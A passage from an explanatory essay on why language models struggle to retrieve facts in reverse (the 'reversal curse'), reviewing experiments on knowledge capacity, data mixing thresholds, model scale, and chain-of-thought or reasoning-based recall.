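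Kitouni and colleagues found some hint of shared structure when they plotted the activations of their varying-rate model in two dimensions. Entities it was trained on in only one direction were arranged in the same regular pattern as the rest, while the next-token model's were disconnected. Such a plot can show that the model organises its entities consistently, but not that one stored fact answers both questions.

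A model can, in principle, store a relation once and use it in both directions. In Kim and colleagues' successful family models, a single matrix described both "husband" and "wife", and changing somebody's spouse also changed related facts. A similar edit would test masked models more directly. If changing the model's answer for Anya's birth city also changed whom it named as born in Princeton, the two answers would have to share something. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured activations but did not edit them. For now, the evidence better supports two separate entries, mainly because withholding practice in one direction completely removed the model's ability to answer in that direction.

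## Larger models and more data

Making a model several times larger has not solved inverse search when each person has only one fixed biography or when every biography puts the name first, even though larger models store more facts and can learn facts that appear less often. Size seemed a plausible explanation because the masking experiments suggest that a model needs one entry for finding Princeton from Anya Forger and another for finding Anya from Princeton. Most of these experiments used small models, which might have lacked room for both.

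### How many facts a model can hold

In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage in bits. Choosing one of $D$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so Anya's birth city, one of 200, takes about 7.6. Her five independent facts and her pronoun take 47.6 bits in total. The model also has to learn which 100,000 of the 160 million possible names exist, which adds about 10.6 bits per person and brings the total to about 58.

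A model may know some of this only partly, so the researchers subtract the uncertainty that remains after training. The number of bits stored per parameter is then

$$R = \frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P},$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $P$ the number of parameters, $N_0$ the number of possible names and $S_0$ the number of possible sets of facts. The model's average loss is $p_1$ on a full name and $p_2$ on all of a person's facts together. The template words don't count. A model that has learned everything has $p_2 = 0$, but $p_1$ is still $\ln N$ because nothing tells it whose biography comes next. If it only guesses the facts, $p_2$ equals $\ln S_0$ and the second term disappears.

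Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. The biographies used new wording and a new sentence order each time a person appeared.

| Training | Highest storage, bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | about 2 |
| Each fact appears 100 times | about 1 |
| 1,000 times, parameters then rounded to 8 bits | about 2 |
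| 1,000 times, parameters then rounded to 4 bits | about 0.7 |

Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored at most 2.3 bits per parameter, and their depth and width made little difference. Llama-style networks did equally well with 1,000 appearances per fact but up to 1.3 times worse with 100. Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a small part of the network, stored only 1.3 times less after full training. If models larger than those tested also store 2 bits per parameter, one with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain.

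*How much can language models memorize?* gives a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because this paper's definition of memorisation separates what a model contains about a particular dataset from what it has learned about the process that generated the data.

Either figure leaves plenty of room for inverse search. The names and facts of 100,000 people need about 5.8 million bits. The default GPT-2 has 88 million parameters, not counting those for tokens that never occur in the biographies, so even at one bit per parameter it could store this information about fifteen times. That is enough for a second copy of every biography, organised by the facts instead of the name, so a lack of capacity can't explain why the model fails to find anyone.

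The measure also counts a fact as stored no matter how the model arrives at it, so two models can store almost the same amount of information but differ greatly in how much of it a user can extract. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a single text per person, repeated 1,000 times, the models still stored almost two bits per parameter, but almost none of these facts were extractable. With varied biographies, most stored facts were extractable for held-out people. Only models close to their capacity limit did noticeably worse; their accuracy was about 1.2 times lower on questions than on the biographies.

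### When biographies are a small part of the text

These models trained only on useful biographies, whereas a commercial model trains mostly on other text. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a simple version of that mixture by taking only an eighth of the training text from useful biographies. The rest described people drawn from a population of 100 million, most of whom never appeared in the training text. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored up to 20 times less useful information than it did without the extra text. Training longer recovered most of the loss. With 1,000 appearances, the model stored only 1.3 times less than it did with 100 appearances and no extra text.

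Adding a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss in stored knowledge after 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a website's name at the top of a page, which a model can use to learn which sources are worth remembering. The extra text did no harm when it consisted of many biographies of the same 1,000 people.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu and colleagues instead mixed real web text with invented biographies. They trained models on this mixture from scratch, using the design of Pythia, a family of open language models. They then tested whether the models could correctly complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". All of their tests of the invented biographies gave the model a person's name and checked whether it could supply a fact about that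 person.

With 320,000 people and 32 billion tokens of training, they varied the size of the model from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Small models scored near zero. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%, and the larger the share of biographies in the text, the smaller the model could be. Varying the share with the size fixed gave a similar threshold. These are averages over three runs for a 70-million-parameter model, where random guessing would score 0.4%:

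| Share of biographies in the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15% or 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%.

Gu and colleagues also found thresholds in the share of biographies in the training data with models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but they did not vary the model size in that range. These runs used only 20,000 and 10,000 people and were very short (two billion and one billion tokens). When the share is small in runs this short, the model also reads each biography only a few times, which could explain part of the effect.

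Too little repetition can't explain the smaller models' low scores. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, sixteen times the usual amount, with biographies making up 20% of the data. This repeated each biography about 3,000 times, yet the model still scored near zero. By the two-bit rule, it had room for about 140 million bits, while the names and facts of 320,000 people need fewer than 20 million.

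The researchers also measured how much training the same model needed to reach a given accuracy at different shares. If it had to read each biography a fixed number of times, halving the share would double the training time. Training time roughly followed this pattern for shares above 40% but grew faster below that. At a share of 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as long as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the larger shares. Training longer soon becomes impractical when biographies are rare.

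### Why accuracy jumps

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by competition for capacity. They assume that a well-trained model uses each bit of capacity where it reduces the total loss most. Let $r$ be the share of biographies and $p$ the frequency of a single fact within them. Storing one bit of that fact then lowers the total loss by $rp$. For web text, they assume that the loss falls with capacity $M$ as $C + AM^{-\alpha}$, where $A$, $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants, so each further bit helps less than the one before. The facts become worth storing when

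$$rp > (1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

A small model still has much to gain from learning ordinary language, which competes with storing biographies for its capacity. The gain from storing a person's facts is the same for everyone, since all biographies are equally common. As models grow, everyone's facts therefore become worth storing at the same point, and accuracy jumps instead of rising gradually.

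This may also explain why longer training helped with Allen-Zhu and Li's mixture but not with this one. The people in their mixture who appear less than once on average give a model almost nothing worth storing, so they may slow learning without taking up much capacity in the end. The web text in this mixture contains patterns that a small model can keep learning for as long as it trains.

The inequality predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model can learn a fact falls as $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. They predicted an exponent of 1.283 from the loss on web text and measured 1.152. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. They found a similar trend on PopQA's real-world questions, where larger models within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2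 families could generally answer questions about less popular subjects. That test is less direct because it used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact occurs in training data.

The theory also implies that removing people from the data can increase the number a model learns. Gu and colleagues tested this on the 410-million-parameter model. They kept biographies at 20% of the text, so with fewer people, each one appeared more often.

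| People kept, out of 1.28 million | Accuracy over all 1.28 million |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% |

For real Wikipedia biographies, the researchers kept everyone in the data and added short entries that listed only a name, birth date and occupation. When these entries lengthened the biographical text by 30%, a model learned about 20 times as many facts. However, the entries begin with the name, so they don't train a model to find the name from the birth date.

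### Larger models and extraction

Model size had little effect on extraction when each person had only one biography. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 682-million-parameter model on single biographies for 1,350 passes, two and a half times as many as the default model. The larger model had about 6,800 parameters per person, compared with about 1,240 in the default. It still failed on the held-out people in both bioS and bioR, whether it was fine-tuned fully or with any of many versions of LoRA.

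They describe both its accuracy and the default model's 9.7% as near zero, so a small improvement over 9.7% would not change their conclusion. They later reported similar results with models of up to a billion parameters and biographies of up to 20 million people. This is not surprising, because a larger network can still predict most of Anya's facts from the ones before them, and further passes over the same text don't remove that shortcut.

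Size seems to help when a model has already learned how to extract facts. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-2 models on new Wikipedia articles and then on questions, which raised accuracy by about 29 points in the 70-billion-parameter model and about 21 points in the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Inverse search with five million people

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the ten inverse tests on up to five million people, using GPT-2, Llama and Mistral architectures with roughly half a billion parameters, about 5.5 times the size of the default GPT-2. Each time a biography appeared in training, its templates and sentence order were chosen again at random, with more than ten trillion possible texts per person. Accuracy was still near zero, almost the same as for the small models.

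Some questions are much more ambiguous in the larger population. With five million people, about 74 share each birth date, so even a perfect search given only a birth date would name the right person just 1.3% of the time. It would be right about 84% of the time given a birth date and city, and about 74% given a major, university and employer. The questions with four or six facts are the useful ones because they still identify almost everybody.

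Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the failure here either. Storing the names and facts of five million people takes about 260 million bits, roughly half of what these networks could hold at one bit per parameter. In the largest runs, training included inverse questions about half the population, or 2.5 million people, compared with 50,000 before, but the models still didn't learn a general rule for reversing facts.

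Half a billion parameters is small compared with a commercial model. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, but Gu and colleagues estimated it at 514 billion parameters from the popularity of the facts it knew. The 95% interval runs from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion, but even the lower end is about 160 times the size of the largest networks in the inverse tests. These tests therefore can't rule out an ability that appears only in much larger models. Caution is warranted because Gu and colleagues also saw accuracy stay near zero over a range of model sizes before it jumped at a threshold.

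I still doubt that size alone would be enough. Competition with web text can't have caused the failure in models trained only on biographies and questions. When a biography gives the name first, the training loss has no term for predicting the name from the facts, whatever the model's size. Much larger models, GPT-3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also failed to reverse facts learned during ordinary fine-tuning. The controlled evidence on inverse search for facts learned during pretraining comes from much smaller models. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on invented biographies, but they didn't test whether the models could identify a person from the facts.

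### GPT-4 in 2023

Between June and September 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Jane Austen's six novels, which had probably appeared many times in both models' training data. They gave the models a sentence and asked for either the next or the previous one. To avoid short sentences such as "What is his name?", they used only pairs of consecutive sentences in which both had 50 to 300 characters. On the 2,873 pairs from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 scored 65.9% for the next sentence and 0.8% for the previous one.

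The researchers could not check what was in GPT-4's training data or how OpenAI had trained it. The task is also harder than naming a person, because the model has to reproduce a whole sentence exactly. Few people who know the book could recite the sentence before a given one.

Allen-Zhu and Li wanted a task that people can do, so they removed one character from each of 2,244 common four-character Chinese idioms. They expected someone with a middle-school education in China to supply a missing first character more than 80% of the time, but they did not test this on people. They report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had great difficulty with inverse search here too. In May 2024 they added a few chosen examples in which newer versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 still failed, which don't show how often the models fail.

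Developers have since replaced these models several times, so neither 0.8% nor the 33% that Berglund and colleagues measured for naming a celebrity from a parent is an estimate for a current model. A comparable test today would have to prevent the model from searching the web or reasoning in writing before it answers. It would also need new examples, because people have discussed the old ones in print. An article about the reversal curse may name Mary Lee Pfeiffer before her son, Tom Cruise, which could add the missing order to a later model's training data.

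A larger model might score higher on real people only because it can learn from fewer texts that put the facts before the name. Suppose web texts name a celebrity before the celebrity's parent 20 times as often as they name the parent first. If a model has to store the two directions separately, the relationship that Gu and colleagues measured implies that a model about 13 times as large as one barely able to learn the common order could also learn the rare one. The larger model could then name the parent when given the celebrity and the celebrity when given the parent, but it would have learned each answer from text in the same order as the question.

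## Reasoning in writing before naming the person

In Allen-Zhu and Li's inverse tests, the models had to give the person's name straight away. Newer commercial models usually write a chain of thought first, intermediate text that they then use as input when answering. This can turn a question the model can't answer directly into several that it can. To find Anya Forger this way, a model would need a series of steps from her facts to her name, each in a direction it has already learned.

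### Stating the facts first

Writing out the steps helps a lot when the first step is easy. Allen-Zhu and Li took models that could state held-out people's birth months almost perfectly and their majors with about 98% accuracy. They fine-tuned them on questions that require one small operation on a stored fact, such as whether Anya was born in an even month. For majors, they gave each of the 100 subjects an invented "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, such as 28 for Communications and 99 for Music. They asked whether Anya's major was luckier than that of Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg, who studied Music, and by how much.

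Some models trained only on bare answers. Others also saw answers that began with the relevant facts, as in "Communications; Music. -71." These are the accuracies on held-out people after training on 50,000 others:

| Question | Guessing | Bare answer | Facts stated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
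| Difference between birth months | 8.3% | 67.2% | 95.4% |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Training a model with written-out facts hardly helped when it then had to answer without writing them, and its accuracy on ranking majors was 55.0%. Adding dots before the answer made no noticeable difference either, so the models needed the facts themselves, not just more room. When they stated the facts first, most of the remaining errors came from misstating them.

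Models that gave only an answer had little trouble translating a major into its score, which they got right 91.7% of the time. They got the score's remainder after division by 5 right only 31.6% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Each major has its own score, so the model only has to replace one label with another, but twenty unrelated majors share each remainder.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's largest run, with five million people, the model learned to rank 100 majors without written steps very inefficiently, but well above guessing. Accuracy rose from 51.4% with 50,000 people in training to 63.8% with a million and 69.7% with 2.5 million. It reached 73.0% if the model had first practised stating single facts. These results don't support the paper's claim that ranking without written steps "barely outperforms random" even with 2.5 million training samples. The claim does hold for subtraction,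 where accuracy was 1.2%, or 3.8% after the same practice. When the model stated the majors first, it scored 94.4% on ranking and 78.9% on subtraction.

GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023. It could state the birth dates of nearly all the celebrities in the test, but when asked to answer only yes or no to whether one celebrity was born before another, it scored 71.1% for people born between 1900 and 1950. It scored 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910, slightly below the 54.5% expected from guessing. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that the amount of relevant training data explains the drop. Dates within one decade are also closer together, which could make them harder to compare.

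### Searching through the names

A question about Anya's luckiness contains her name, which the model can use to retrieve her major before answering. An inverse question gives the facts and asks for the name, so the model has no intermediate fact to write down first. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that, in general, a chain of thought can help a model work with evidence it already has, but doesn't guarantee that the model can retrieve in reverse a fact it learned in the forward direction.

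The model still contains the information in principle, because an outside program could use Bayes' rule to score all 100,000 names against the given facts. Allen-Zhu and Li did not report running this search, so this conclusion comes from the rule, not from an experiment.

The model's recall wouldn't have to be very good. Suppose it gives each correct fact a probability of only 10% and spreads the rest evenly over the other values, so that each wrong value gets less than 1%. Each of Anya's facts would then be at least ten times as probable under her name as under the name of someone with a different value, and only a person who shared all the given facts could tie with her. Real errors are less evenly spread, though, and a model that wrongly gave Anya's facts a high probability under someone else's name could rank that person first.

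The search might work even with the models trained on one fixed biography per person, which answered only 9.7% of forward questions. If the question included all six facts, the program could put them in their usual order after each name and measure how probable the resulting biography was. This would only require models to predict the facts in their biographies, which these models did almost perfectly. With better models, the search should also come close to the 52% ceiling on questions that give only a birth date, where accuracy stayed at 0.0% after reverse training.

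The search would be slow, though. A sentence with a name, a birth date and a birth city has about 20 tokens, so trying every name for one question would take about two million tokens. The biographies total just over seven million, and an ordinary text search could find "October 2, 1996" in them almost instantly.

Outside an experiment, there may be no complete list of names to try. In *RECALL*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) apply the same rule to finding the text that comes before a given passage. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so they propose scoring only a small set of candidates, which must be found without already knowing the answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because they supply the candidates. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) uses a model that reads from right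 to left and scores each option by how probable the question is given that option.

### Verse numbers and other routes back

In some texts, a model can retrieve an earlier passage using only forward steps. GPT-4 could almost never give the previous sentence of a Jane Austen novel, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that it could often give the previous verse of the Bible. It first wrote the number of the given verse, such as 9:5, then subtracted one and recited verse 9:4. This works because some texts print the number after the verse, which trains the model to go from verse to number, while others print it before, which trains the model to go from number to verse. Because each step runs forward, Allen-Zhu and Li don't count this as true inverse search. They suggest adding line numbers to important documents so that models can retrieve earlier lines in the same way.

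The placement of the numbers probably matters, because if the same number appears at both ends of a line, a model can copy the second from the first, just as it could copy Anya's name when the biography repeated it. Putting the number before the line in some copies and after it in others would prevent this.

A network can still learn to recall an item that it could have copied from earlier in the sequence. Nwadike and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 100 sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. When they gave it only 264, it produced 79 and then 155, so it had learned to go from 264 back to the start of the sequence. This link was much easier to learn than one from several widely shared facts to a person, because each number belonged to only one sequence.

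Numbering the biographies would add little, because a number printed after Anya's facts would serve the same purpose as her name in that position. The model would probably still need most of the facts to produce the number. Line numbers are more useful in long documents, where rewriting every passage in reverse order would take far more text.

Nwadike and colleagues also found a way to get models to recall the previous line in famous texts that aren't numbered. GPT-4 and several other models could not give the line before one line of the US national anthem, even when told to reason step by step. The researchers then split the task in two, first asking the model for the lines around the given line and then having it pick out the previous one. With this method, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 succeeded on all the well-known poems, speeches and nursery rhymes tested.

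They propose that repeated phrases, such as a title, lead the model back to earlier parts of the text. The models may also have recited these short texts from the beginning, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart without access to the training data. Either way, the model needs familiar text to start from, which someone who knows only Anya's birthday and birth city can't provide.

### Training a model to search its memory

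Chaudhry and colleagues trained a model to suggest names and then check them. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, mixed with its ordinary instruction and reasoning data to preserve those skills. A separate Gemini model then wrote a few example chains of thought. It was given the right answers but had to write as if it were working them out.

In these examples, the writer was allowed to recall a fact only while thinking about its subject, so thinking about the Eiffel Tower could not bring back a sentence about France. If the facts recalled about the question's subject did not help, the writer had to propose other subjects and check what it knew about each. The method is meant to work around this one-way recall without changing it.

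After fine-tuning on these examples, the model went through reinforcement learning. It wrote its own chains of thought, and training reinforced those that ended in correct answers.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of reversal. In a non-strict reversal, the model can reach the answer through several other facts it has learned, while in a strict reversal it can only invert the original statement. They tested both kinds on two sets of 350 invented categories each and used reinforcement learning on only one set.

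The chains of thought helped most when the model could combine facts. If it had learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, for example, it could work out that dogs are warm-blooded. On some questions of this kind, it did about as well as a model with the entire training text in its prompt. The skill also carried over to the second set of categories.

Strict reversals remained difficult. Reasoning did worse than rewriting the training text on the first set, but better on the second, which nobody had rewritten. Even on the second set, it did much worse than having the text in the prompt.

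The test closest to inverse search used 120 fictitious celebrities. For 60 of them, the training text always put the name before the facts. The researchers used half of these 60 for reinforcement learning questions and tested the model on the other half. They also trained it to output random names from the list, so that it could still produce names it had never given as answers.

Without a chain of thought, the model failed even with 16 attempts per question. Sixteen random names from the list would include the right one about one time in eight, so allowing the model to say the names was not enough. With a chain of thought, the model sometimes succeeded. Its accuracy was low on the first attempt and rose with more attempts, but stayed below that of the model with the training text in its prompt.

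In one successful case, the model had to name a free-diver who had swum with the mythical Kraken. It recalled one celebrity after another, along with what each was known for, and rejected them because they were architects, writers or astronauts. The right person, Dominic Mullins, was the 23rd different name it considered, and it checked five more names before answering. Each check went from a name to its description, so the model never had to recall a fact in reverse.

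This method can fail if the right name never comes up or if the model remembers the wrong description for it. The second error seems to occur in the Dominic Mullins example, where the model recalls two archaeologists discovering the same ancient city and two authors writing the same mystery series. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), each description in the original data belongs to only one person, so at least two of these recollections were probably false. They did no harm because neither concerned the diver. The example chains of thought had deliberately included false memories followed by corrections, which may have taught the model to make such errors as well as to catch them.

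Reasoning may not account for the whole gain. In the celebrity test, the comparison model without a chain of thought had not gone through reinforcement learning, which can improve factual accuracy by itself. Names from the test could also have appeared in the chains of thought that training reinforced. Chaudhry and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because first-attempt accuracy was close to the accuracy on strict reversals in the second set of categories, where they had prevented such leakage.

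This kind of search is practical for a list of 120 celebrities but not for a population of 100,000. The model considered 28 different names in the example, and 28 random names would include the right one 23% of the time with 120 people but only 0.03% of the time with 100,000. Even if it never repeated a name, it would have to check about 50,000 people on average, which at 25 tokens each is more than a million tokens of reasoning for one question. It could not shorten the search by considering only people born in Princeton, because listing them would itself require inverse search.

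*Latent learning* suggests showing the model its original training text again when needed. In those experiments, the model used what it had learned more flexibly when an idealised retrieval system always found the relevant text. For Anya, however, finding her biography from her birth date would already solve the problem, so the retrieval system would be doing the inverse search instead of the model.

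### Reasoning models and real facts

Commercial models do much better on reversed questions about real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asked for whatever the article mentioned second, and a reverse question asked for whatever it mentioned first. For example, if an article says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the reverse question asks which band played its first gig there. They compared each model's answers only on facts it could reproduce when given the preceding part of the article.

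Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones. Reasoning raised the first score by 12 points and the second by 19, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Reasoning can therefore nearly remove the difference on facts of this kind, but this result doesn't show that it can reverse facts learned in only one order. The 74% score without reasoning suggests that GPT-5 had learned many of the facts in both orders, though nobody outside OpenAI can check its training text. Reasoning may have helped the model recall a less common text that put the facts first, and it may also have produced a few likely bands to check.

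In a multiple-choice version, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling the answer. The result doesn't necessarily show this, because once "Oasis" is among the options, a model can retrieve facts about Oasis and compare them with the question, which requires only the forward direction.

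Ordinary fine-tuning failed in the four-name test by Lampinen and colleagues, but they measured how probable each name was after the description, without giving the model the names to check.

Two other studies did not test reversal, but they suggest how reasoning helps recall. One of them, *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of factual questions was still 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning switched off, so the extra computation helped by itself. The dots in the biography experiments did not help in this way. The difference may be that Gemini had been trained to reason at length.

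The content of the reasoning helped more. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts that the model had recalled, removed statements that directly revealed the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement over repeated attempts. Reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer, a risk that also applies when a model checks candidates from memory.

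Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to improve this kind of recall. They rewarded the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS for correct answers to trivia questions, and its accuracy on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%. The trained model often reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning instead of reasoning more deeply, so part of the gain may come from better first guesses.

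Related facts can help a model find a real person because they may lead it to a text in which the name comes next. For example, a model asked about an actor's mother might recall a family interview that introduces her before her son. In the biographies, however, Anya's facts are independent of one another, and no other text connects them to her, so recalling more about Princeton or Communications would not help the model find her name.
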